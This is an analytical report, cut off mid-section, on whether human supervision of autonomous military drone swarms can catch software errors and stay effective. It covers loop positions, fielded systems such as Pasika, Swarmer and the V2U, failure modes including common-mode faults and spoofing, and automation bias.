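# Human supervision of autonomous drone swarms and how long it remains effective

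## What a drone swarm is and where a human supervisor fits in

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate with one another in flight and that people command as a group. Israel reported using one in Gaza in 2021, Ukrainian units have flown small ones in combat since about 2024, and Russia, China and the United States are among the countries developing their own. Much of a swarm's appeal is that it could need fewer people to operate. Even a small drone can take up to six people to fly and maintain, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint from The Economist, and commanders would much rather put one person in charge of many drones.

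Most of the armed forces and companies involved also promise that a person will supervise the attacks. That promise rests on two claims. The compensation claim is that human supervision can make up for unreliable software, for example by catching the mistake when it takes a tractor for a tank. The durability claim is that this supervision will stay effective, and that armies will keep using it, after their opponents automate too. Either claim could be true without the other, since armies might remove supervisors within five years even if they catch nearly every error today, or keep them for decades even if they approve whatever appears on the screen.

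Testing these claims requires knowing what the supervisor does. Supervising can mean looking at every target, watching a screen with an abort button in reach, or marking an area on a map the night before the mission.

### Swarms, salvos and light shows

Specialists disagree about how much coordination a group needs before it counts as a swarm. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, require only three or more uncrewed machines under one command, working toward a shared objective. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, require the drones to keep a common picture of the situation, divide the work among themselves and carry on when any one of them drops out, with no central controller and no lead drone. A hundred drones under one operator do not meet that definition, and Bates and Quick had found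 no swarm anywhere that did. (Bates runs a company that licenses this kind of software for military use, so she has an interest in the strict definition, but the technical distinction is real.) Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, went further and told Janes that swarming means a coordinated strike without operator involvement. By that definition, a supervised swarm is a contradiction in terms.

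A more useful definition of a swarm is a group of machines in which each one's behaviour depends partly on what the others are doing, and the person gives orders to the group. This distinguishes swarms from three things people often confuse with them.

A salvo is a group of weapons launched together that each act independently, but it can closely resemble a swarm. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, in service for more than 20 years, can fly in salvoes in which the first missile takes the highest-priority target, the second takes the next, and so on. The Straits Times counts this as the simplest kind of swarm, although no missile needs to react to another. Russia's V2U attack drones come a little closer to a swarm. Each has wings of a different colour, and if the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the target. The method is fragile because a drone that loses sight of the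 one ahead may act before its turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same.

Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid of June 2025 on Russian bomber bases, looks more like a large salvo of very capable munitions than a swarm. Human pilots flew the drones, and where the signal failed, onboard software compared the camera feed with stored images of bombers and steered for the weak points. This made the drones partly autonomous, but a drone that can recognise a bomber by itself does not need to coordinate with its neighbours. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, however, treats the ability to find a target without steady human steering as the threshold of swarming.

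Drone light shows are easier to classify. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Robert Tollast points out that the Chinese displays that inspire so much talk of swarms are entirely pre-programmed. Each drone follows its own scripted path to produce the pattern.

A single pilot may also handle several drones. According to a defence industry source cited by the Russian news agency TASS and relayed by the Institute for the Study of War, Russian operators can now switch control from one first-person-view (FPV) drone to another while the rest fly on in cruise mode. FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a live camera feed. The pilot still steers only one drone at a time.

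Tollast calls what exists today "single operator, multi-platform", and most systems in the field sit near the bottom of the scale, which makes them easier to supervise. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich compared control architectures from the existing literature and concluded that real-time human oversight works best when a central node makes the decisions. They think active human participation becomes virtually impossible in a fully decentralised swarm, where behaviour emerges from many local interactions. If they are right, the supervisor's job will get harder as engineers get closer to the swarm that Bates and Quick want. But Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich's ratings are qualitative, and their conclusion seems too strong when applied only to permission to attack. A decentralised swarm could still hold its fire until a person sends a signal, provided the signal can get through.

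### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the sequence of finding, identifying, selecting and attacking one target. For example, a camera picks up a warm shape under some trees (find). A person or a program works out that the shape is a truck and whose truck it is (identify), then chooses it from everything in view as the target (select). If the rules call for it, a person consents to the attack (approve). A drone dives at the truck (attack), and a camera checks whether the truck is burning or whether another drone should follow (assess). Software can perform every step except approval, which by definition takes a person.

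Military writers describe the person's place in this sequence in terms of a "loop". *In the loop* means no attack happens until a person approves it. *On the loop* means the machine attacks unless a supervising person stops it in time. *Out of the loop* means that after launch, the machine selects and attacks targets with no chance for a person to intervene.

| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
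|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person, or machine with a person checking | Machine; a person may watch | Machine |
| Select | Person, or machine proposes | Machine | Machine |
| Approve | Person must act | No such step | No such step |
| Attack | Machine, after approval | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |
| Assess | Person or machine | Person or machine | Machine, or a person afterwards |

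If the supervisor does nothing, whether from distraction, overload or a jammed radio, a swarm with a person in the loop doesn't attack, but one with a person on the loop goes ahead. An on-the-loop swarm that loses its radio link therefore becomes an out-of-the-loop swarm, unless its software is programmed to stop the attack when it receives no signal.

Out-of-the-loop attacks may already have happened. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two reported cases from 2026. In the first, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that ten Ukrainian drones without a communications link used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. In the second, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and investigators found a processor and cameras in it but apparently no antenna. Neither case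 is well documented, because the first relies on the developer's account and the second drone's autonomy was inferred from its wreckage.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has its own terms for these positions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches each term to a position. A "semi-autonomous" weapon, which engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, has a human in the loop. An "operator-supervised autonomous" weapon has a human on the loop, and an "autonomous" weapon without such supervision has the human out of the loop. The directive classes operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so a weapon the Pentagon calls autonomous may still have a human supervisor.

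Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich extend "on the loop" further, to include a supervisor who reviews the system's actions periodically or afterwards and one who sets constraints before it starts. Both roles are useful, but neither belongs in the same category as watching live with the power to stop the system. A review after an attack cannot prevent it, and a person who sets limits before launch may have no way to intervene later.

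A swarm can be highly autonomous in flight and still have a person in the loop. Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công*, a Vietnamese news report, describes such a test, which the Russian state arms company Rostec announced in 2026. Ten fixed-wing attack drones exchanged data and searched for targets by themselves. One found a target and sent its coordinates to the rest. Software set the order of attack and assigned a drone to record the result. The group attacked only after the operator had confirmed the target, which was the only step a person performed in Rostec's account.

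The same drone can also be supervised in different ways at different times. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones from the American company Anduril. These drones can carry out a whole mission unaided, and Anduril has marketed them with the operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop. The difference lies in procedure and settings, which an army under pressure can change much faster than it can replace its drones.

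### Pasika and Swarmer

Ukrainian units already use Pasika ("apiary"), a system from the Lviv company Sine Engineering, in combat. *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders* (Hambling, 2025) describes how it divides the work between operator and software. The operator picks spots on a map and launches several FPV drones, together or one after another. The software flies each drone to its spot and keeps it clear of the others. Jamming often blocks satellite navigation near the front, so the drones find their position from the signals of small ground radios, which is less precise but keeps them on course.

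When the drones arrive, they orbit and wait. The operator switches between their video feeds to find and choose a target. Some drones carry a guidance module from another manufacturer. The operator locks this module onto the target, and it steers the drone the rest of the way. The operator can then turn to the next drone, which is already overhead. A Ukrainian National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud told The Economist that this has worked very well against massed Russian assaults, which can move too fast for drones that arrive one at a time.

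Sine's founders insist that Pasika is not an autonomous swarm. They have a point about coordination, since the drones do little more for one another than stay apart and pass messages. In a strike of this kind, a person finds, identifies, selects and approves the target, and the machine does the flying. Pasika is therefore a poor test of the compensation claim, however well it performs, because its software proposes no targets and the operator has no wrong proposals to catch. When the system hits the wrong vehicle, the mistake was probably made by the person who chose it.

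In another Pasika mode, heavy bomber drones can fly automated missions against buildings and firing positions that someone has already located. A person still chooses each target, but does so before take-off, so the choice doesn't take into account anyone who enters a building afterwards.

Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, hands more of the engagement to software. Its usual team is one scout drone and two small bombers under a single operator, with a planner and a navigator alongside. A Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the system more than a hundred times described the routine to The Wall Street Journal, whose report To Vima published as *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*. The operator gives the drones a zone to search and the command to engage when an enemy position comes into view. The scout maps a route for the bombers, and the drones' software decides which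 bomber drops its load and when. According to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, the software bases this decision on distance, battery charge and remaining munitions, and the bombers keep attacking until the system registers the target as destroyed. The drones therefore coordinate with each other, though on a tiny scale, and the software also assesses whether the attack has succeeded.

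The officer's description doesn't make clear whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop. If the operator orders the attack after the sighting, they have seen the trench on video and approved an attack on it, so they are in the loop. If the operator gives a standing order to attack along with the search zone, the software identifies the target and the operator can only abort, so they are on the loop. The operator is more likely in the loop. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* describes the operator ordering strikes on targets marked in the scout's video. Fink and Westlake (2026), writing in *NATO Drones* as developers of Swarmer's software, also describe an operator who confirms the target and makes the final decision. However, much of this evidence comes from the company, and an observer on the ground could not tell the two procedures apart.

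On the compensation claim, Fink and Westlake warn that autonomy cannot make up for unreliable information and may only speed up the consequences. They deserve credit for saying so, since they are selling the product. Human approval has the same limit, because an operator who confirms a target based on a bad intelligence report also confirms the report's mistake.

### What the two control phrases require

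Governments rarely promise a particular loop position. They promise a quality of control, usually in one of two phrases.

"Meaningful human control" is the usual phrase in international debate for the principle that people must keep sufficient control over decisions to use force. Nobody has agreed how much control is sufficient. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that military practice has been setting a low standard for decades. Ship-mounted air defence guns and missiles have had fully automatic modes since the 1970s. In the French Crotale missile system, software detects and tracks targets, and the operator has a short time to override its choice of sensor. States have long treated such arrangements as acceptable. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich hold that meaningful control in high-stakes missions calls for a human on the loop, preferably in real time.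 Neither the principle nor existing practice requires a person to approve each attack.

US Directive 3000.09 requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the setting. The directive does not require human approval of each attack. It allows autonomous weapons, subject to review by senior officials, and waives that review for some operator-supervised weapons, such as those that defend a base against incoming attacks too numerous or too fast for people to handle one at a time. Gallego (2026) noted in a letter to the defence secretary that the White House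 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive in June 2026.

Requiring a person to approve each attack is not always the stricter standard, because a person in the loop can still have very little control. Bode found that people still authorise specific attacks in many of the systems she studied, but they often have only a couple of seconds to decide and little grasp of what the software is doing.

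### One button press, ten targets

Suppose an operator presses a button once and ten drones leave to attack ten targets. The operator's position in the loop depends on what the operator looked at beforehand and what the drones may do afterwards, so the button press alone doesn't determine it.

If an operator studies video of ten parked vehicles, marks each one as a target and then orders the attack, a person has approved every strike. The operator is in the loop, and the weapon is semi-autonomous under the American definition. Defense and Munitions reported a smaller version of this at Camp Blanding in Florida, where one operator used Auterion software to command three drones that destroyed three separate targets with live warheads. In a demonstration of Auterion's swarm-control program described by iHLS, the operator selected targets on a screen and left the execution to the drones. If one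 drone went down, another took over its target. This changes which drone hits which target but not the list of targets, so the operator's approval still holds.

An operator might instead look at one wide picture of a column of ten trucks and approve the whole column. The directive also permits this, because an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous. But the operator has not examined each truck. If the software identifies each truck correctly 95 times in 100, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets at least one of the ten wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. An operator who checks a close-up of each truck gets a proper look at any that the software got wrong, while an operator who approves the column may never see them. American policy puts both operators in the loop, but only the first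 is in a position to catch the software's mistakes, as the compensation claim requires.

The operator might instead draw a square on the map and send the drones against any tank inside it. The directive explicitly says that a type of target, such as a model of tank, is not a specific target group, so the software is selecting the targets and the weapon is autonomous. The operator is on the loop if they see each choice in time to call it off, and out of the loop if all they can do is launch the drones. Staying on the loop is much harder with ten drones than with one, because if all ten dive within the same few seconds, an operator who sees the first go wrong has no time to stop the other nine.

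A commander's approval can also become outdated while the drones are in flight. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, and the formation the commander approved as a target no longer exists. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, software decides which of them belonged to the formation, and the directive does not settle whether the commander's approval covers those attacks.

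## How swarms fail and which failures a person could correct

A supervisor can make up for a machine's mistake only if the mistake shows on something the supervisor is watching and there is still time to respond usefully. Many swarm failures fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

Swarms fail in four main ways. A drone can crash or disappear before it attacks. It can attack something its users did not want to hit. Several drones can each work properly and still get in one another's way. And the enemy can trick them, for example with decoys or false navigation signals.

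| Failure | Effect of sending more drones | Could a supervisor see it? | Could a supervisor correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a machine | Makes up for the loss | Yes, the video or signal stops | Only by sending another drone |
| Attack on the wrong target | More wrong attacks | Yes, if a clear picture arrives before the attack | Yes, by refusing or aborting |
| Faulty coordination | One drone's mistake can spread to more of them | Only with a view of the whole group | Sometimes, by halting the group |
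| Deception by the enemy | The same trick can work on all of them | Only with information the enemy has not falsified | Yes, if the radio link works |

### Lost drones

Armies often lose small drones, and they plan for it. The American company Anduril has said that heavy jamming early in the war in Ukraine left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent, according to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. If each drone independently has a 10 percent chance of hitting the target, an army that sends 22 has about a 90 percent chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). At 15 percent, 15 drones are enough. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law says its add-on guidance module, which costs from $150, raises hit rates two to five times. If so, an army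 starting from a 10 percent hit rate would need only 4 to 11 drones instead of 22.

Trials also produce crashes, but the published reports don't show how often. In November 2025, an Anduril Altius drone fell 8,000 feet to the ground at an Air Force base in Florida, and a second Altius spiralled down in a separate test, according to an Air Force test summary cited in OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Anduril called such failures isolated examples across hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed.

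Supervisors can do little to help when a swarm loses a drone. They can see its video feed go dead and send another drone, but software such as Auterion's already reassigns the lost drone's target to a neighbouring drone.

However, the calculation above leaves out the harm a miss can do. If 22 drones set out with a 10 percent hit rate, about 20 fail to hit the target, and many of those come down elsewhere with a live warhead. That may not matter much over open fields, but it can kill people in a city.

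### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

Something like this seems to have killed the three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from The New York Times's investigation of the attack. Operators had programmed a group of about six Molniya drones, a cheap Russian fixed-wing type, to fly to a petrol station 14 km from the front line. Near the end of the flight, the software selected what to hit, most likely propane tanks. One drone failed to get round a building near the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. It struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. A 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, died.

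On this account, the software may well have recognised the tanks correctly, and the drones failed on the last stretch of the flight. A pilot with a live picture might have steered round the building or put the drone down somewhere empty, but the drones had no radio link, so nobody could intervene. Supervising the flight would also not have changed the decision to attack a petrol station in a city, which people had made before launch.

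Evidence beyond the missing antennas also suggests that the drone was fully autonomous. Ukrainian specialists said its small Nvidia computer was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that listed the kinds of target it would attack. None of the drones in the group was transmitting. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, however. Reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, but the Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, of the Washington think tank CSIS, called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

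The attack also differed from the way Russia normally uses the Molniya. In the mass-produced versions, an operator locks onto a target and the software only follows it, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The software tracks whatever stands out and moves in the picture without classifying it as a tank or a bus, so it doesn't warn an operator who locks onto the wrong vehicle.

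### Attacks on the wrong target

Larger swarms make more wrong attacks. If N drones each make one attack, and each attack has a probability e of hitting the wrong target, the expected number of wrong attacks is N × e. At an error rate of 2 percent, ten drones make one wrong attack every five missions on average, a hundred make two per mission, and a thousand make 20. Because the error rate is the same at every size, a commander may feel that a larger swarm is just as reliable, even though it hurts more people. Spare drones can't make up for wrong attacks the way they can for crashes.

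Engineers could require two drones to agree on a target before either attacks. If the drones' errors were independent, the error rate would fall from 2 percent to 0.04 percent (0.02²). But two drones with the same camera and the same trained software tend to misread the same object in the same way, so the real gain would probably be much smaller.

A person is a more promising second check, because people and software tend to make different mistakes. A supervisor who sees a clear picture of a tractor in time can refuse to attack it, though supervisors may not always do so. But a person is unlikely to catch an error in information that they and the software both rely on. In the Iran war, software reportedly used outdated data to identify a school as a target for an American strike, and the people overseeing it missed the mistake, according to War on the Rocks (2026).

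The 2 percent in these examples is an assumption, and there is little published data to replace it. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but the increase could reflect more launches as well as better software. In tests the ministry ran that month, each drone had to lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A drone that would also attack an ambulance could pass this test. The hit rates from Anduril and The Fourth Law have the same limitation, and both companies sell drones or drone parts.

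We therefore can't calculate the reliability shortfall from these figures. The shortfall is the gap between how often a system acts as intended in combat conditions and how often it must do so for its use to be acceptable. An army would need to know how often its software picks the wrong target in combat and decide how often is too often. Without both numbers, it's hard to say how large a shortfall a supervisor would have to make up for.

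### When every drone has the same fault

The average number of wrong attacks can hide a much worse problem, common-mode failure, in which a fault or deception makes many machines fail in the same way at once. Drones in a swarm often run identical software, so whatever confuses one may confuse all of them.

Suppose an army sends out 100 drones, each of which attacks the wrong thing on 2 percent of missions. The drones might err independently, or they might all share a flaw, so that the conditions that trigger it, such as low sun on wet roofs, make all 100 err on the same mission.

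| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong attacks per mission | 2 | 2 |
| Missions with no wrong attack | 13% | 98% |
| Missions with ten or more wrong attacks | About 1 in 30,000 | 2% |
| Wrong attacks when the flaw appears | Does not apply | 100 |

The formula N × e gives an average of two wrong attacks for both swarms, because the average doesn't depend on whether the errors occur together. But the swarm with the shared flaw looks almost perfect until the flaw appears. If the army flies 50 trial missions, the flaw has a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never appearing, and testers could then easily conclude that this swarm is safer than the one with independent errors. Real swarms probably fall between these extremes, since some errors depend on a single drone's angle of view and others on training data that all the drones share.

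The US Navy had a fairly harmless common-mode failure in May 2025, when it tried to launch 30 drone boats. Boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal account reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Crews worked overnight and were still towing boats to shore at 9 the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled, while Anduril says a software fault, which it later fixed, affected several vessels. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration.

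Everyone could see this failure, but dealing with it still took a night of towing. Fortunately, the boats stopped in response to the fault. A swarm whose software mistakes a row of buses for military trucks would continue unless a person stopped it.

Shared flaws are easier for a supervisor to notice than independent errors, because a hundred drones all heading for a market are more conspicuous than two wrong choices in a hundred. If the drones attack one at a time over ten minutes, rather than all at once, a supervisor who notices the first few mistakes can call off the rest.

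### The V2U and faulty coordination

Drones can also fail as a group when no single drone has a fault. The best-known example is Russia's V2U, a small propeller-driven attack drone with a warhead of about 3 kg. Russia first used it in combat in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has examined recovered V2Us, said Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day by mid-May (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). They fly in groups of two to about six. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reported that Ukraine's military intelligence described autonomous target search and selection as the drone's key feature.

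In The Straits Times' account of the V2U's coloured wings, each drone takes its turn to attack by watching the one ahead. Russia has not published the exact rule, but a failure could run like this:

1. Red, orange, yellow and green drones circle above four vehicles and are due to attack in that order.
2. Red passes behind smoke, and orange's camera loses it.
3. Orange's software treats red as gone and attacks red's target early.
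4. Yellow follows orange, and green follows yellow, each one place ahead of its turn.
5. Red comes out of the smoke and dives at a vehicle that orange has already hit. The fourth vehicle escapes.

Every drone in this example followed its instructions, but a drone hidden by smoke looks the same to the camera behind it as one that has been shot down. The software has to carry on without a missing drone, because waiting for one that had been shot down would stall the attack. CSIS describes V2Us doing something similar in flight, taking evasive action after losing one of the group and then regrouping. This rule lets the swarm survive losses, but it can also cause the swarm to attack in the wrong order when a missing drone is only hidden.

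The role of the colours is uncertain. Beskrestnov said they help the drones recognise one another and stay in formation, which is a simpler function than setting the order of attack. CSIS says the drones' behaviour is consistent with visual recognition of the markings, but calls this an inference it can't confirm.

Coordination can turn one bad choice of target into several attacks, which is a greater danger than a wasted warhead. In May 2025, Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region after apparently detecting vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market. The drones formed a circle and then dived. CSIS says the group left its planned mission to do this and treats the case as evidence that the drones made decisions as a group.

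That may be right, but the evidence is thin. V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still carried modems for the mobile phone network, and the Long War Journal notes that an operator could use such a link to fly the drone manually. A person may therefore have been involved at Velykyi Burluk. Or the software may have worked as intended, since both armies use civilian vehicles and Russia may have programmed the V2U to attack them. A supervisor might catch a recognition error, but would have no reason to stop an attack that the army wanted.

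A supervisor would need to see the whole group to stop a failure like the one in the smoke, because each drone's video would show a normal attack on a real vehicle. They would also need a way to halt the group after the first early dive. V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external communication system, so their operators could do neither.

American trials with drone boats suggest that a person who is present and paying attention may not be able to correct a failure either. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an autonomous boat out of a Californian harbour when the drone suddenly accelerated, swerved and capsized the towboat, throwing its captain into the water. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, explains that an operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the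 lock on the drone's autonomy mode. In that mode, the software had to keep the drone 80 metres away from every other object, including the boat towing it. The captain could see what was happening but had no way to take control. Afterwards, the drone boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of the mode they were in.

In another test the following month, one drone boat stalled, and a second hit it and vaulted over its deck. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) reports that the operators were still trying to diagnose the first boat's software problem when the second boat hit it. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software.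 The supervisor of an aerial swarm could easily face the same problem, with one faulty machine taking up the attention that the others need.

### Decoys and false signals

An enemy can also cause failures on purpose, and will repeat whatever works. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of satellite signals. In spoofing, a transmitter on the ground imitates those signals to make the receiver calculate the wrong position. If the calculated position is 50 km too far east, a drone that steers perfectly will end up 50 km west of its target.

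Ukraine says Russian electronic warfare sent two of its drones off course into Latvia on 7 May 2026. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, reported that they crossed from Russian airspace and hit an oil storage site at Rēzekne, 40 km from the border. The strike damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody, but Latvia's defence minister resigned over it. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and said Russia had deliberately diverted them from targets in Russia.

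Höller calls this the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia uses the tactic. Sybiha said investigations had proved it, but Jauns.lv's *Падение дронов в Латвии* (2026), a Latvian news report, described that proof as alleged. Ukraine also had an obvious interest in blaming Russia after hitting a friendly country. Diversion seems plausible to me because Ukrainian drones had already strayed into all three Baltic states in March. But in his statement, Sybiha didn't explain how it was done or why the drones hit an oil site, the kind of target Ukraine often attacks in Russia. They could have hit it by chance, or they could have carried software that recognises storage tanks and found some in Latvia.

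A supervisor might not notice that a spoofed drone has gone off course. The drone reports its calculated position, so the supervisor's map would show it on course. Live video could reveal the error if someone compared the terrain it shows with the map, but this requires a working link and a person who has reason to doubt the map. The same false signal can divert every drone in the area that relies on satellite navigation, so spoofing is a common-mode failure that the enemy can trigger.

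People can sometimes see through tricks aimed at drone cameras. In Zaporizhzhia, residents have started stretching plastic sheets at an angle over gas tanks so that drone software won't recognise the shape, according to the Slovene news report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*. If this works against one drone, it should work against every drone with the same software, at least until someone retrains the software. A human pilot would probably guess what was under the sheet.

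Other decoys fool people about as well as they fool software. Ukraine mixes decoys with armed drones in its long-range attacks to exhaust Russian air defences, according to London Loves Business' *Ukraine unveils drone swarm tactics as Russia's air defences come under strain* (2026). If a defender used a swarm of interceptor drones, a supervisor looking at the same radar picture as the software might be no better at telling which incoming aircraft carried explosives. Shooting down a decoy only wastes an interceptor, so the defender may reasonably let the software attack every incoming aircraft. That policy would be much worse for a swarm searching a town for trucks, because it could attack civilian vehicles.

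## When a human check catches the machine's errors

A supervisor who reviews the software's proposals works like a filter, stopping some of the wrong attacks and, inevitably, some of the right ones. Two numbers describe how well the filter works. The catch rate, c, is the share of the machine's wrong proposals that the supervisor stops. The false refusal rate, r, is the share of its correct proposals that the supervisor stops too. If the machine makes N proposals and a fraction e of them are wrong, then:

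- wrong attacks that remain = N × e × (1 − c)
- correct attacks lost = N × (1 − e) × r

For example, if a machine proposes 1,000 attacks and 100 of them are wrong, a supervisor who catches 70 percent of the wrong ones and refuses 5 percent of the correct ones lets 30 wrong attacks through and blocks 45 correct ones. A supervisor who catches only 20 percent of the wrong ones lets 80 through.

| Machine and supervisor | Wrong attacks | Correct attacks carried out |
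|---|---|---|
| 10% errors, no supervisor | 100 | 900 |
| 10% errors, supervisor catches 70% | 30 | 855 |
| 10% errors, supervisor catches 20% | 80 | 855 |
| 5% errors, no supervisor | 50 | 950 |

An army could instead improve the software and leave out the supervisor. Halving the error rate from 10 percent to 5 percent would cut wrong attacks from 100 to 50, so supervising the old machine leaves fewer wrong attacks only if the supervisor catches more than half of its errors. More generally, supervising a machine with error rate e leaves fewer wrong attacks than replacing it with an unsupervised machine that has a lower error rate e′ only if the supervisor's catch rate, c, is greater than 1 − e′/e. If engineers could cut errors from 10 percent to 1 percent, a supervisor of the old machine would need to catch more than 90 percent of its errors to do better.

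The supervisor who catches 70 percent of the machine's errors allows 20 fewer wrong attacks than the better machine makes, but the army also carries out 95 fewer correct ones. A commander who is losing a battle may not accept that trade.

An army can also improve the software and keep the supervisor. If 5 percent of 1,000 proposed attacks are wrong and the supervisor catches 70 percent of those errors, 15 wrong attacks remain. But supervisors may check less carefully when the machine is nearly always right. If the catch rate fell from 70 to 40 percent as the error rate halved from 10 to 5 percent, 30 wrong attacks would remain, as many as before the improvement.

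A catch rate also means little without the false refusal rate. A supervisor who refuses every proposal catches every error. One who refuses every fifth proposal without looking catches 20 percent of the errors but also blocks 20 percent of the correct attacks. A useful supervisor has to refuse wrong proposals much more often than correct ones.

### What a high catch rate requires

A supervisor needs information that can reveal the error, time to examine it, training to recognise it and authority to refuse. Bode and Watts (2021) studied 28 air defence systems and give a similar list in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They want operators to know how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, to understand the wider situation, and to be able to question the system's choices and abort an attack.

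Information limits how much the other three can help. If half of a machine's errors come from data that the supervisor also relies on, the supervisor can't detect those errors. A supervisor who catches 90 percent of the rest catches only 45 percent overall, which is below the break-even point in the example above. Longer training or a calmer control room could raise the overall rate to 50 percent at most.

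Live video from a drone gives a supervisor information that is only partly independent of the software. The supervisor may recognise a tractor that the software has labelled a tank, but if the picture is too blurred, they have little evidence besides the label. If the screen shows only a map with a red "tank" symbol, the supervisor is approving the software's conclusion without seeing the evidence. A second drone at a different angle, a radio report from nearby troops or a recent list of civilian sites would help much more than a larger map.

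Supervisors also need enough time for each decision, which is harder to provide when many drones need decisions at once. Even with formal authority to refuse, a supervisor who expects to be punished for letting a real enemy escape but not for approving a mistake will learn to approve.

### Automation bias and vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can make a person act on a wrong recommendation, which lowers the catch rate. It can also make a person fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The filter formula doesn't cover this second error, because a machine that misses an approaching enemy makes no proposal to review.

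More reliable automation can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a good reason to worry that people will catch a smaller share of the machine's errors as software improves.

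Supervisors also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. If one in 1,000 of a machine's proposals is wrong and a supervisor reviews 50 a day, the supervisor sees a wrong one about every 20 days, and checking carefully in between never changes the outcome. In a 2004 email, an American general asked how to keep air defence crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

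John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who began working with the Patriot air defence system in the late 1970s, concludes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are very poor at monitoring automation and stepping in when it fails. Operators who no longer do the task themselves lose track of the situation, so they notice trouble later and take longer to respond. Over the years, they can also lose the skill they would need to take over. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to sustain a high level of vigilance.

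### Experiments on the public and on cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. It tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail.

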